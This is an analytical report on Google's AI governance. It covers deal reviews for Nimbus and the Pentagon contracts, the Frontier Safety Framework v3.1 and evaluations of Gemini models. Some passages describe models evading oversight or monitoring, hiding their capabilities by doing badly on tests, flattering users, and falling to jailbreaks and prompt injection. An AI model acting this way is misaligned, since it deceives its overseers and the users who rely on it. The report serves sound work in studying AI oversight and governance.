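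According to the first report, Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, would personally approve the bid with full knowledge of the risks. Neither newspaper mentions a vote by Cloud's deal committee. Google told the Times that it follows a consistent process for public-sector contracts, including compliance with the AI Principles, so the committee may have approved the deal. Or Nimbus may have fallen outside the committee's remit because it was a sale of mostly standard cloud services.

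The people who assessed Nimbus saw the main dangers and proposed remedies, but Google took the contract without the most important remedies. In the lending case, Google could carry out the reviewers' decision on its own by not building something. Following BSR's advice required the customer's agreement, and after Israel refused to write the Principles into the contract, Google could insist on them only by giving up the deal.

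### The Pentagon agreements of 2025 and 2026

In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts with Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages of contract papers, many heavily redacted, that The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit. The companies agreed to build prototypes of AI tools to "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making", for uses from logistics and intelligence to "warfighting". All four contracts provide for the company and the military to share information with each other. Building prototypes for one client is the kind of custom work that Google Cloud set up its deal review to examine.

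In December the Pentagon chose Google's Gemini for Government for GenAI.mil, a platform for its roughly three million civilian and military staff. Bloomberg's *Pentagon Picks Google AI Platform for Its Millions of Employees* (2025) reported that Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, said it would help the military analyse video and imagery quickly, which is close to what Project Maven was for.

Google did withdraw from one military project in this period, a $100 million Pentagon contest for technology to control swarms of autonomous drones by voice. According to The Next Web, the software would turn a spoken word such as "left" into digital instructions for the drones. Google's proposal was among the successful ones, but on 11 February 2026, a few weeks after submitting it, the company told the government that it was dropping out. Its official reason was a lack of resources, but Bloomberg's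 *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) reports, citing internal records, that the decision followed an ethics review.

The records, as reported, do not identify the reviewers or give their reasons. The review probably mattered, since there would otherwise be little reason to record it. But it apparently finished only after Google had entered the contest and advanced, later than Frey's account suggests.

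Then, on 27 April 2026, reports appeared that Google had amended its Pentagon contract to make Gemini available on classified networks. The text is not public. Reuters could not verify the first report of its terms, according to The Jerusalem Post, and in September Biddle was still waiting for the government to release Google's classified agreement. The reported terms are these:

- The Pentagon may use the models for "any lawful government purpose".
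- The system "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons that lack "appropriate human oversight and control".
- Google gets no right to "control or veto lawful Government operational decision-making".
- Google must help to change its safety settings and filters when the government asks.

The first and last of these come from Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*. The second uses "should not", which is weaker than "shall not", and its limit on "domestic" surveillance does not cover surveillance of foreigners. It also does not rule out autonomous weapons with human oversight, and nobody outside the agreement knows who decides how much oversight is "appropriate". Since Google cannot veto lawful operations, the Pentagon seems to make the final decision. Turner, the former DeepMind researcher, considers the wording non-binding and weaker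 than OpenAI's.

Google defends its agreement with the Pentagon as providing access to its commercial models through an API, a standard way for other software to connect to them, under "industry-standard practices and terms". In the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*, a spokesperson said Google supports government agencies in logistics, cybersecurity, diplomatic translation, fleet maintenance and the defence of critical infrastructure. The spokesperson also said Google still agrees that AI has no place in mass surveillance at home, or in autonomous weapons that lack proper human oversight.

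The commercial-model argument matters for the review because, under the 2020 rules, a sale of standard products gets less scrutiny than a custom project. If Google treated the agreement as ordinary API access, Google might have skipped the deal committee. But a promise to adjust the safety filters for one customer looks like custom work. Turner also finds the term "API" misleading, guessing that Google would install servers inside the military's isolated network and never see the requests.

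None of the reports on the classified agreement describes an AI Principles review. Google has said in general that public-sector contracts go through a process that includes the Principles, which suggests that this agreement was reviewed, but the company has not said who reviewed it or what they concluded.

More than 600 employees had signed a letter urging Pichai to refuse. They argued that "the only way to guarantee" that Google avoided such harms was "to reject any classified workloads", as quoted in International Business Times UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. Rejecting them all would also have ruled out harmless classified work, such as translating diplomatic cables. Turner signed the letter despite thinking it drew the line in the wrong place.

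Turner's own, narrower proposal ran to 25 pages of contract language and oversight rules. It would let Google sell AI for missile defence, for example, but not for choosing targets without human control. A seven-member body appointed by the chief scientist, with two members from Cloud, would advise on contracts and could delay a deal by up to ten days. Executives could overrule the body, but a yearly report to all AI staff would disclose when they had. Hassabis asked for two senior policy employees to evaluate the plan. Their staff seemed enthusiastic but expected an answer to take months, and Google signed the agreement within weeks. Turner learned of it from a group chat and says Google never announced it internally.

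Turner resigned, as did a Google director, whose departure Collins (2026) reported in June in *Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass*. Turner's essay suggests that deal reviews were hard to see even from inside DeepMind. Turner had campaigned about military contracts for months, but cites news of the drone contest as a sign that Google "apparently" had an ethics review that could stop something.

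### What the 2025 rewrite changed for deals

Before the rewrite, deal reviewers could cite the list of banned applications. Turner credits that list with Google's 2018 decision to drop its bid for a $10 billion contract. As late as November 2023, Kaganovich and colleagues listed two of the banned applications, weapons and surveillance that violates international norms, as areas that Cloud would not pursue.

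Google signed the troubling Nimbus deal even under the old text, and it still did not go ahead with the drone contest under the new one. Because the new text has no ban on weapons, the reviewers in the drone case presumably had to rely on weighing risks against benefits, which was apparently enough to reject it.

The new test is harder to apply to the classified agreement. Turner asks how Google can weigh benefits against harms when it does not know which lawful purposes the Pentagon will choose. Google could base its estimate on the uses it expects, such as logistics and translation. But the contract also allows the worst lawful uses, and if Google leaves those out, it will nearly always conclude that it should sign. Under the 2018 text, Google could have argued that Gemini is a general tool whose principal purpose is not to injure anyone, but it would at least have had to make that argument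 to employees who could cite the ban.

### Whether deal reviewers see the frontier test results

No public document shows that Google's deal reviewers received the results of a model's frontier evaluation. This is unsurprising for the lending project and the original Nimbus decision, because Google did not publish the Frontier Safety Framework until May 2024. The Pentagon agreements and the drone contest came later, but nothing published about them mentions such results.

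The closest thing to public evidence that test results reach the people assessing a customer is a sentence on Google Cloud's 2025 page, where Google writes that reviewers understand that risks "might be different at the model level and at the application level". That sentence is about product reviews, and it doesn't establish that anyone passes the results on. Google may share them internally without disclosing it, and would have good reasons not to publish the details, especially for a classified contract.

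The Pentagon has the right to ask for changes to the filters, so the people negotiating the contract need to know whether the model's approval depended on a filter before they agree to alter it. Some changes would be harmless, since a military chemist with a security clearance is less likely to poison someone than an anonymous member of the public. But Google has not said whether it must repeat any tests after changing the filters for a customer, or who would have to approve the change.

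## How a frontier model is evaluated and approved

Google tests a frontier model for severe risks before it can know every product and customer that will use the model. The current procedure is the *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1*, published on 17 April 2026. Google DeepMind still listed it as the newest version at the end of July, and Google's October report on Gemini 4 Argon uses the framework's categories.

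The procedure has five stages. Google first decides which dangers to look for (risk identification) and estimates what a model could contribute to them without safeguards (inherent risk assessment). It then adds safeguards (risk mitigation), estimates how much danger remains (residual risk assessment) and decides whether that is acceptable (risk acceptance determination).

Many models don't need all five stages. If the second stage shows that a model has reached none of the Framework's capability levels, Google deems its risk acceptable, although it may still add safeguards. The second stage is the most important because the later checks apply only to models found to have reached a level. If testers underestimate a model's capabilities at this stage, the later checks won't correct the mistake.

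### The Critical Capability Levels

Google has so far identified four areas of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; cyber attack; harmful manipulation; and a combined area for AI research and misalignment. Misalignment means a model works against what its developers want. For each area, Google traces the main ways a model could lead to severe harm and determines the minimum capabilities a model would need to do so, called the Critical Capability Level.

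| Area | A model reaches the critical level if it... | Recommended security |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN weapons | helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | Level 2+ |
| Cyber attack | helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale | Level 2+ |
| Harmful manipulation (exploratory) | can systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, adding expected harm on a severe scale | Level 2+ |
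| AI research: acceleration | has been used to make AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate | Level 3 |
| AI research: automation | can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same total cost | Level 4 |

For weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation, Google counts only the harm a model adds compared with a world without generative AI. If someone planning a poisoning could learn a step just as easily from a textbook, a model that explains the step adds little harm.

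The definitions used to contain some numbers. In Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025), a model reached one of the two cyber levels if it cut the resources needed for a major attack by "an order of magnitude or more". The same edition gave twice the 2020–2024 rate as an example of accelerated AI progress. Google dropped both figures in *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0* (2025) and did not restore them in version 3.1. The figures were rough and hard to measure, but a tester who found that a model cut the resources needed threefold would have known it was below that cyber level. Under the present wording, the tester has to argue about whether the extra harm is "severe".

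Google also changed the acceleration level in version 3.0. It had covered any model that "can or has been used" to speed up AI development, and now covers one that "has been used" to do so. When Google tests for weapons knowledge, it has to allow for outsiders who may try much harder than its testers to get answers out of the model. But it doesn't expect anyone to put significantly more effort into AI research than it does, so its own rate of progress is good evidence of whether a model has reached the acceleration level. Because a model reaches this level only after AI progress has sped up, the earlier warning described below is more important here than for the other levels.

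The security levels address theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A thief who copies them can strip out the safeguards. Google borrows its levels from RAND, an American research institute, and added level 2+ in version 3.1 to address threats from insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. Examples of measures at this level include background checks, searches of training data for tampering, and a 24-hour response team. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside commentary, welcomes the change because insiders are an increasingly recognised threat to AI companies.

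Google recommends level 4 for automated AI research, but adds that the whole industry must adopt it. Google argues that expensive protection at one company does little for society if a thief can take an equally capable model from another.

### Alert thresholds and Tracked Capability Levels

Google sets an alert threshold slightly below each Critical Capability Level. Suppose its experts thought that a model able to complete nine of ten simulated break-ins had reached the critical cyber level. They might set the alert at seven to give themselves time to prepare before a better version completed nine. Google can also use expert opinion and other evidence to set the threshold.

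Once a model crosses an alert threshold, Google analyses how close it is to the critical level and draws up a response plan. The plan usually includes safeguards, but if Google decides that the model is still far from the critical level and its risks are acceptable, the plan may raise the alert threshold instead. This is reasonable when a test proves too easy, but it also means that crossing the threshold does not commit Google to any particular safeguard.

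A Tracked Capability Level marks a smaller harm. The level for CBRN weapons applies when a model gives people with low to medium resources enough help to create a material risk of attacks causing "significant but not severe harm". A model might be at this level if it could help someone poison the guests at one hotel but not the population of a city, though this example is only a guess at where the line falls.

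The other tracked level is Stealth and Situational Awareness. Situational awareness is a model's ability to discover and use facts about where it is running, such as whether anyone reads its output. Stealth is its ability to get around basic oversight. A model reaches the level when it has enough of both that, without extra safeguards, Google "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control".

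| Marker | What it means | Where Google uses it | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert threshold | A critical level may be close | Below each critical level | Closer analysis and a response plan |
| Tracked Capability Level | Significant harm is possible without safeguards | CBRN weapons; stealth and situational awareness | Residual risk assessment |
| Critical Capability Level | Severe harm is possible without safeguards | All four areas | Residual risk assessment and a safety case |

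The stealth level began in version 2.0, where Google DeepMind used almost the same words to define a *critical* level for deceptive alignment, its term for AI that deliberately undermines human control. That version also had a second, higher level for models that could do this undetected even while someone monitored their written reasoning. In version 3.0, Google called both levels illustrative and attached no rules for accepting the risk. In version 3.1, it made the lower one a tracked level and removed the higher one.

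So Google has downgraded this ability from critical to significant. The level also has more practical effect than it did in version 3.0, because a model that reaches it must undergo periodic risk assessments, which cover high-risk uses inside Google. If Google finds the risk from internal use unacceptable, it must add safeguards such as monitoring the model's reasoning. Removing the higher level is harder to defend. A model that could evade such monitoring would be more dangerous, and Google would now have to handle it under the stealth level or the AI research levels, neither of which mentions the failure of monitoring.

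### What triggers a full assessment

Google calls the full set of tests a critical capability assessment. It is due before a new frontier model is first deployed externally, except for the small, private releases mentioned earlier. The main tests are early warning evaluations, each built around a particular way the model could lead to harm. Testers may give the model more computing time, as a capable attacker would. They also consider tests by outsiders and, once a model is in use, incident reports.

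A later version of the same model needs another full assessment only if it meets two conditions:

1. It has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better than the last version that went through a full assessment.
2. Google believes that the gain could materially undermine its reasons for thinking the risk acceptable.

Version 3.0 required only the first of these and gave the second as the reason a gain in capability called for new tests. Now that the second is also a condition, Google can skip a full assessment when a model improves in a way that seems harmless, such as translating Finnish better. This saves experts' time, but someone now has to judge whether an improvement is harmless before the tests that would show it have been run.

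Google makes that judgement with a smaller check after a round of post-training, the later stage of training that shapes how a model behaves. Google looks at the model's size, origins and scores on general benchmarks, and may run lighter versions of the early warning evaluations. It can use the same check on models that are not at the frontier. Comparing each version with the last one fully assessed is a good rule, because small gains between successive versions could otherwise add up to a large one without triggering a new assessment.

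The Gemini 3 family shows why a company would want a shortcut. Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, a web page of public summaries of its models, lists cards for Gemini 3.5 Flash, 3.6 Flash, 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash dated from 19 May to 2 September 2026. Full weapons and cyber assessments for four releases in under four months would take a lot of work, especially if some of them barely differed.

How the rule applies to each release is less obvious. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) describes the model as based on 3.6 Flash, with improvements to "its core reasoning foundation". Better reasoning could matter for nearly every area the Framework covers, so the first condition may well have been met. The second depends on how close earlier versions were to a level. If the next release comes from a new original training run, it is a new model, and if it is also at the frontier, it needs a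 full assessment even if it shares the family name.

### Safeguards, safety cases and acceptable risk

When a model reaches a tracked or critical level, Google develops safeguards and tests them repeatedly. For misuse, these can include training the model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring conversations, suspending accounts, checking users' identities and fixing jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. For AI research and misalignment, Google can also limit what the model can access and have its actions audited.

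Google then estimates how much risk is left in a residual risk assessment. If the model has reached a critical level, Google must supplement the assessment with a safety case, an argument that someone else can check. For a cyber model, Google might argue that attackers are very unlikely to get serious help from it, citing the share of harmful requests it refused and the results of jailbreak attempts. In version 2.0, Google DeepMind described two other forms of safety case for a model that might try to undermine its overseers. The developer could argue that the model was incapable of doing so, or that a monitoring system would catch it. For the second argument, the developer would have to test the monitoring system by attacking it.

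If a model reaches a misuse level, Google has to approve the remaining risk before deploying it externally, but not before its own staff use it, because it considers background checks and access restrictions enough to deal with employees who might misuse the model. At the AI research levels and the stealth level, Google must also approve the risk before high-risk internal uses, because a model that escapes control can do damage without being released. Google can continue developing a model at any level without approving the deployment safeguards, but it must still judge that the weights are secure enough.

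"Acceptable" has no numerical definition. For misuse, Google lists five things that its assessment could consider:

- how well the safeguards work;
- how likely misuse is, how bad it would be, and how likely someone is to get past the safeguards;
- how widely Google plans to release the model;
- what other publicly available models can do, and how well protected they are;
- how often people have tried this kind of misuse before, and how serious it was.

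The fourth item concerns what other companies have released. If a rival has already released a model that is equally good at planning cyber attacks and has weaker safeguards, an attacker who can't get help from Gemini will use the rival's model. Google's release would then add little harm, and strict safeguards would mostly inconvenience honest users. This reasoning is sound for a single release by a single company.

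This reasoning works less well when every company uses it. One careless release can lower the standard for all the others, and each company can truthfully say that its own model added little. A second dangerous model can also add risk, for example if it answers requests that the first one refuses, or if it reaches many more people. Google decides whether a model has reached a misuse level by comparing it with a world without generative AI, but decides whether the risk is acceptable partly by comparing it with other AI models. A model could therefore be clearly above a critical level and still pass with modest safeguards, because its rivals are above the level too.

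Google has relaxed its comparison with rivals' models over time. In version 2.0, Google applied it to security against theft. For example, Google might lower the recommended security level if similar models were widely available and had "not demonstrably caused or contributed to severe risks". In version 3.0, Google replaced the condition about severe risks with one about the other models having weaker security, and extended the comparison to the safeguards on a released model. For AI research, where the model's own behaviour may be the danger, Google does not list rivals' models among the reasons for accepting weaker deployment safeguards.

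Google can accept less than the recommended level of security for a model if it judges existing protection adequate, for instance because it matches the protection of similar models elsewhere. It can also publish the model's weights if it decides that the benefits outweigh the risks. Publishing them removes all protection against theft, and Google cannot reverse it if its judgement proves wrong.

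### Who gives the approval

Under version 3.1, Google may externally deploy a model that has reached a level only after "the appropriate governance function" finds the residual risk acceptable. Google does not name this function. Earlier versions gave more detail on some decisions, but not on this one.

| Version | Who approves the response plan | Who approves the safety case or remaining risk | Which deployments need that approval |
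|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, February 2025 | Corporate bodies, with three councils named as examples | An unnamed corporate governance body | General release |
| 3.0, September 2025 | Not stated | An unnamed governance function | External; also large-scale internal for AI research |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Not stated | An unnamed governance function | External; also high-risk internal for AI research and misalignment |

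The three councils in version 2.0 were the two at DeepMind described earlier and Google's Trust & Compliance Council. One of them, the AGI Safety Council, also had to periodically review how Google was carrying out the Framework. None of them had an explicit role in approving the safety case. In the post announcing that version, Google DeepMind (2025) promised general release only if the "appropriate corporate governance body" approved the case, but it didn't name the body there either.

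In version 3.0, Google removed the councils' names and the requirement that anyone approve the response plan. It also removed a sentence saying that the plan might put deployment or further development "on hold" until adequate safeguards were ready. Google can still refuse to release a model because the approval rule remains, but the text no longer lists pausing development as an option.

Other changes made the rules stricter. Version 2.0 required approval only before general release, so a large but restricted release could have happened before approval. Since version 3.0, the rule has covered external deployments in general. Version 3.1's change from "large-scale" to "high-risk" internal uses also seems sensible, because a small team that lets a model rewrite Google's security systems is more dangerous than thousands of employees who use it to summarise meetings.

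The Launch Review forum is the obvious candidate for the unnamed function, since it approves model releases according to Google's (2026) February report. Version 3.1, published two months later, does not mention the forum. The forum may judge both the residual risk and the release, or a specialist body may judge the risk before the forum decides on the release, also considering cost, quality and timing. The second arrangement would be safer if the forum could not overrule a finding that the risk was unacceptable. Google's wording suggests that it couldn't, because deployment may take place "only after" the risk is accepted.

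The launch forum is less suited to some of the "appropriate governance function's" other duties. The function also approves high-risk internal uses, which involve no release for the forum to consider. It reviews important changes to a safety case after release, when new incidents may have weakened the argument, and decides whether a small private release can go ahead without a full assessment. The phrase could cover different bodies for different duties, so the forum that approved a model may not be the body that accepted its residual risk.

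### Gemini 3 Pro

Gemini 3 Pro was the first model of the Gemini 3 family. Google DeepMind published the *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) in November 2025, about two months after version 3.0 of the Framework. The company says the card contains more of the essential information than earlier cards did. The full evaluation results and mitigation plans are in a separate safety report, which Google DeepMind links from its frontier safety page.

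Under version 3.0, Google could release the model if it found that the model had reached no Critical Capability Level, in which case the model's severe risks counted as acceptable straight away. Otherwise, the governance function had to find the safety case adequate for every level the model had reached. Someone checking the release can start with the verdict for each area in the safety report, then look for a safety case wherever the verdict is that the model reached a level.

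Those verdicts also mean something different from verdicts under version 3.1, because in November 2025 there was no tracked level for weapons and the stealth level was only illustrative. A model could therefore pass in every area even if it could help with an attack that caused significant but not severe harm, since version 3.0 did not require Google to look for that ability.

The next large update, Gemini 3.1 Pro, came in February 2026, when version 3.0 of the framework still applied. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) described it as the next iteration in the series and Google's most advanced model for complex tasks at the time. That description implies a material gain in performance, which was enough by itself to call for a further risk assessment under that version.

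### Gemini 4 Argon

On 30 September 2026 Google announced the restricted release of Gemini 4 Argon, its most powerful model. According to AFP, Google limited the model to vetted cybersecurity experts to keep hackers from misusing it, and voluntarily gave the US government early access. Kavukcuoglu, the new head of DeepMind, wrote that releasing such capabilities safely "requires a phased approach".

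The experts got access through Google's Fairwind Program. Kovacs (2026) reported in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* that Argon had found a critical vulnerability in software used by hospitals worldwide. This explains why Google would want defenders to have the model first, and without the usual restrictions. Someone repairing hospital software needs to know exactly how an attack would work, and a restricted model may refuse to explain it. An attacker could use the same explanation, so Google had to rely on choosing the users carefully.

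The restriction lasted 13 days. The model has been on general release since 13 October, when Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced in *Gemini 4 Argon* that developers, businesses, scientists and consumers could all use it. Google's October safety report still describes the Fairwind Program as a form of "trusted access".

That report covers all four areas of the Framework:

| Area | What Google assessed | Findings and restrictions |
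|---|---|---|
| CBRN weapons | Critical and tracked levels; tests by outsiders; resistance to chemical and biological jailbreaks | Safeguards tested for coverage and jailbreaks |
| Cyber attack | Critical level; tests by outsiders; resistance to cyber jailbreaks | Vetted defenders only until 13 October; special access continues |
| Harmful manipulation | Critical level; tests by outsiders | No part in the announced reason for the delay |
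| AI research and misalignment | Critical and tracked levels; the model's tendency to cheat or overreach | No significant overall acceleration of AI research; some parts becoming automated, with people still involved |

Google's findings on AI research correspond closely to the Framework's definitions of the critical levels, and imply that Argon was below both. A model reaches the acceleration level if its use has made AI progress substantially faster, and Google found no significant acceleration of the research process from end to end. A model reaches the automation level if it can do all the work of a research team, and Google found that people were still involved. The second finding also shows that Google's researchers had already handed over part of their work.

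Google tested Argon's misuse safeguards for cyber attack and CBRN weapons. Version 3.1 requires such tests once a model reaches a level, but Google also adds safeguards earlier as a precaution, so the tests alone don't show that Argon reached one. Google's formal verdict on each misuse area is in the conclusion of the report's misuse section.

In the part on weapons, Google also examined whether Argon recognised that it was being tested and deliberately did badly. This matters for the whole procedure because a model that hides what it can do will seem to be below every level, and Google will then accept its risk without a safety case or any test of the safeguards.

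If Argon had reached a misuse level, the governance function had to make at least two decisions, because Google must judge the extra harm from each proposed deployment. For the September release, it could rely on the small number of users and on Google's identity checks. By 13 October it could rely on neither, so the safeguards themselves had to be good enough to stop anonymous attackers. The US government's early access also counted as an external deployment under Google's definition. If that access began before 30 September, the assessment was also due before 30 September, unless Google treated the access as a low-risk release.

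The delay probably did some good because defenders could look for flaws before criminals had the same tool. But thirteen days is a short time for hospitals around the world to install fixes, and attackers may find flaws that the defenders missed. The Launch Review forum, which was probably still part of Kavukcuoglu's organisation, presumably approved both releases, and Kavukcuoglu announced them.

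## Which review answers for which harm

Google limits the Frontier Safety Framework to "possible severe risks stemming from high-impact capabilities" of its frontier models, and leaves other risks to its wider responsibility practices under the AI Principles. A harm therefore belongs to the Framework if it could be severe and comes from an unusually powerful capability of the model. If a Gemini model gives someone dangerous advice about chemicals, which review should have caught it depends on those two conditions, not on the subject alone.

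AI Principles review covers an unfair lending tool, however many people it harms, because a much weaker model could do the same damage. A chatbot that explains which two cleaning products produce a toxic gas when mixed also shows no special ability, even though the subject is chemical. The Framework would apply if the chatbot could guide an amateur through making a nerve agent.

This division dates from the first version of the Framework in 2024, in which Google described the Framework as dealing with severe risks "at the model level". Google DeepMind (2025) wrote that the Framework addresses risks "in proportion to their severity". The tracked levels of April 2026 extended the Framework to some significant but less than severe harms, though only for weapons and stealth. Google still leaves cyber attacks of that severity to its wider practices.

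The scope clause is a little ambiguous. Google writes that the wider practices address other risks "in addition to the severe risks in scope of the Framework". Read literally, this means the product reviewers are a second check on severe risks, but Google doesn't describe them testing for such risks.

Google also checks models for ordinary harms, so the division is not simply between models and applications. Before releasing Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind tested it against content policies on topics such as hate speech and medical advice, and carried out "Ethics & Safety Reviews". Specialists from outside the development team also tried to provoke bad answers, a method known as red teaming. A frontier model is therefore checked for both kinds of harm before its release, while the review of an application built on it mostly covers ordinary harms.

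### Eight harms

The table below draws on Google's February 2026 report, the Framework and the published model cards. A dagger (†) marks an inference from Google's general descriptions. "Governance function" means the unnamed body that accepts residual risk once a model has reached a capability level.

| Harm | Review responsible | Evidence | Threshold | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfair bias | AI Principles review | Hate-speech tests; comparisons between groups† | None published | Application forums† |
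| Privacy | AI Principles review | Filtering of training data; tests for leaks† | None published | Application forums† |
| Child safety | AI Principles review, for models and applications | Red teaming by specialists | Required launch thresholds, values unpublished | Launch Review forum†; application forums† |
| Medical error | AI Principles review; regulators for medical devices | Content tests; clinical studies for diagnostic tools | No advice against medical consensus | Application forums†; regulators |
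| Dangerous instructions | Both | Content tests; weapons tests by experts | Content policy; tracked and critical weapons levels | Launch forums†; governance function |
| Cyber misuse | Both | Monitoring of accounts; simulated hacking | Prohibited Use Policy; critical cyber level | Launch forums†; governance function |
| Manipulation | Both | Tests for flattery; studies of people's beliefs and behaviour | None published for flattery; critical manipulation level | Launch forums†; governance function |
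| Loss of human control | Mostly the Framework | Stealth and awareness tests; trials of agents on simulated websites | Tracked stealth level; critical AI research levels | Governance function; application forums for agents† |

Child safety is the only ordinary harm for which the model cards for Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.7 Flash mention a required pass mark. For other content, Google DeepMind mainly compares a model with its predecessor. Gemini 3.7 Flash did 1.17 percentage points worse than 3.6 Flash on the automated test of text answers. Staff reviewed the flagged answers and judged the losses to be overwhelmingly false alarms or not egregious. A change this small shouldn't stop a launch, but small losses could add up over several versions. Google DeepMind partly guards against this by comparing 3.7 Flash with the older Gemini 3.1 Pro when it looks for problems outside its strict policies.

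The evidence on bias is more limited. A hate-speech test can catch a model that insults an ethnic group, but not one that gives the group's members lower credit scores. To find that kind of bias, someone has to test the finished application on realistic applicants. Google (2025) also reported that the Gemini app, Google Cloud and its Workspace office software had been through certification under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. Certification is some evidence of orderly management, but it doesn't set a limit on how unequal an application's results may be.

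The most detailed answers on privacy are in the *Google Transparency Report* from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), which scored Google's replies to a long questionnaire. Google said that it filters "certain personal information" out of training data and that its content policies are meant to stop Gemini from revealing harmful personal data. CRFM gave Google credit for explaining why it filters this information, but not for explaining how.

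The evidence can vary widely within one row, as it does for medical error. Google first checked the accuracy of its AI for diabetic eye disease screening on existing data. It then ran a large study on patients in India and Thailand and obtained a CE mark, which a medical device needs for sale in the European Union. Gemini's policy rules out only medical advice "contrary to scientific or medical consensus", so it doesn't cover advice that agrees with the consensus but is wrong for the patient who asked.

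Loss of human control can also be as ordinary as an AI agent booking the wrong flight. In the Chrome browser, Google requires the user to confirm purchases, social media posts and the use of passwords, and a separate model can veto actions that don't match what the user wanted. The Framework deals with a model that could escape oversight altogether. In tests for this risk, Google DeepMind found that Gemini 3.7 Flash could detect when it was being tested but could not get around the restrictions.

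### Weapons information

Gemini's content policies forbid "instructing in activities that could cause real-world harm". A single answer that does this breaks the policy, and a content tester doesn't need to check whether the same information is already publicly available. Instructions for making a pipe bomb break the policy but don't count towards the Framework's weapons levels, which cover only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

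The harm becomes severe when a model supplies enough of the missing steps for someone with modest resources to carry out a very large attack. In November 2025 Google DeepMind found that Gemini 3 Pro's answers were accurate and "occasionally actionable", but generally not new, complete or detailed enough to help such a person much.

By August 2026 the results were more worrying. Some of the experts who tested Gemini 3.7 Flash got accurate, usable information for every step of both attack scenarios they tried. Google DeepMind concluded that the model had crossed the alert threshold but had not reached the critical level, because average scores were modest and the model gave some details only when an expert steered the conversation. This reasoning fits the definition of the critical level, which is about people with low to medium resources, who often wouldn't know what to ask. But it holds only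 if nobody who does know shares the questions with them.

Google DeepMind also ruled out the lower, tracked level for the same model "with reasonable confidence". This is odd, because the model came close to the higher, critical level. The model card doesn't explain why. The tracked level may be only just below the critical one, or the testers may have used different scenarios for each.

Content testers and filters will probably catch a forbidden answer first, but most of them probably can't determine whether a laboratory procedure would work. The weapons experts can, but they do most of their work before release. If users later find a new way to get such a procedure from the model, the people monitoring accounts will probably see it before the experts do.

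### Cyber misuse

Google's Prohibited Use Policy forbids using its models to compromise other people's security, so asking Gemini for an email that tricks a neighbour into revealing a password is a breach. The Framework covers "high impact" attacks. Many serious crimes, such as locking a small company out of its files and demanding a ransom, are worse than the password email but fall short of "high impact". The Framework has no tracked level for cyber, so Google's wider practices have to deal with these crimes.

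The two reviews also use different evidence. The Framework's testers measure a model's skill with simulated hacking tasks. Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard challenges in an older set but completed none of the 13 in a newer set from start to finish. The model had crossed the alert threshold but was below the critical level. Gemini 3.7 Flash received the same verdict nine months later.

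Staff who monitor accounts see what people try to do, which a skill test can't predict. They might find thousands of small frauds, none of them severe, that together cost more than one attack on a power station. It is debatable whether these frauds would together count as a "high impact" attack, but the monitoring staff would have the data on them. Google's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon covers account enforcement alongside the safeguards built into the model, so according to the report, at least, the people assessing severe cyber risk take this work into account.

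Cyber harm can come from someone other than the model's user. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document, and the victim's own AI assistant follows them. Google reported that Gemini 3 had become better at resisting such attacks. Prompt injection is mostly a matter for product security because a model can follow hidden instructions without being good at hacking. A model that is easily tricked may be more dangerous to its user than a more capable one.

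### Flattery and persuasion

Chatbots tend to agree with their users, a fault that researchers call sycophancy. If a user announces a plan to stop taking heart medication, a sycophantic chatbot might praise the decision. Google aims to reduce sycophancy in its products and reported progress with Gemini 3.

The Framework covers persuasion strong enough to cause severe harm. Testers measure it by studying people who talk to the model one-on-one. Google DeepMind found that Gemini 3 Pro was more manipulative than a baseline without generative AI, but not significantly more than earlier models. The critical level is defined against a world with no generative AI, so the comparison with earlier models offers only limited reassurance.

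Google DeepMind again found some ability to influence people when it tested Gemini 3.7 Flash, but the result was below the alert threshold. It also acknowledged that tests may not bring out a model's full ability and that attackers could use the model on many people at once. Moderate persuasive skill could therefore cause severe harm if, for example, a political group ran millions of conversations before an election. Google's October report on Argon has no section on manipulation in its chapter on misuse safeguards.

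Flattery also fits the Framework badly because Google classes harmful manipulation as misuse, meaning that somebody uses the model to cause harm. When a model flatters users by default, no attacker is involved. If that flattery led a hundred thousand people to stop taking their medication, the harm would be severe in scale, but it would probably still count as a product fault.

Short tests could easily miss this kind of harm, since flattery can build up over weeks, and users' families may notice it before any tester does. Google DeepMind listed "possible degradation in multi-turn conversations" as one of the two main risks for Gemini 3 Pro. Inside Google, the responsibility unit that moved to Global Affairs is probably best placed to recognise the problem, because it has studied the psychological effects of chatbots as well as severe risks.

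### How the two reviews connect

Both reviews rely on many of the same safeguards. Google trains its models to follow its content policies and adds filters around them, and the Framework lists the same kinds of measures as ways to prevent severe misuse. Safety training protects every application because it is part of the model, but a filter protects an application only if the developers leave it on. Shared safeguards can therefore protect an application without reviewers on either side learning what the other side found, and sharing them gives neither side a way to stop a launch.

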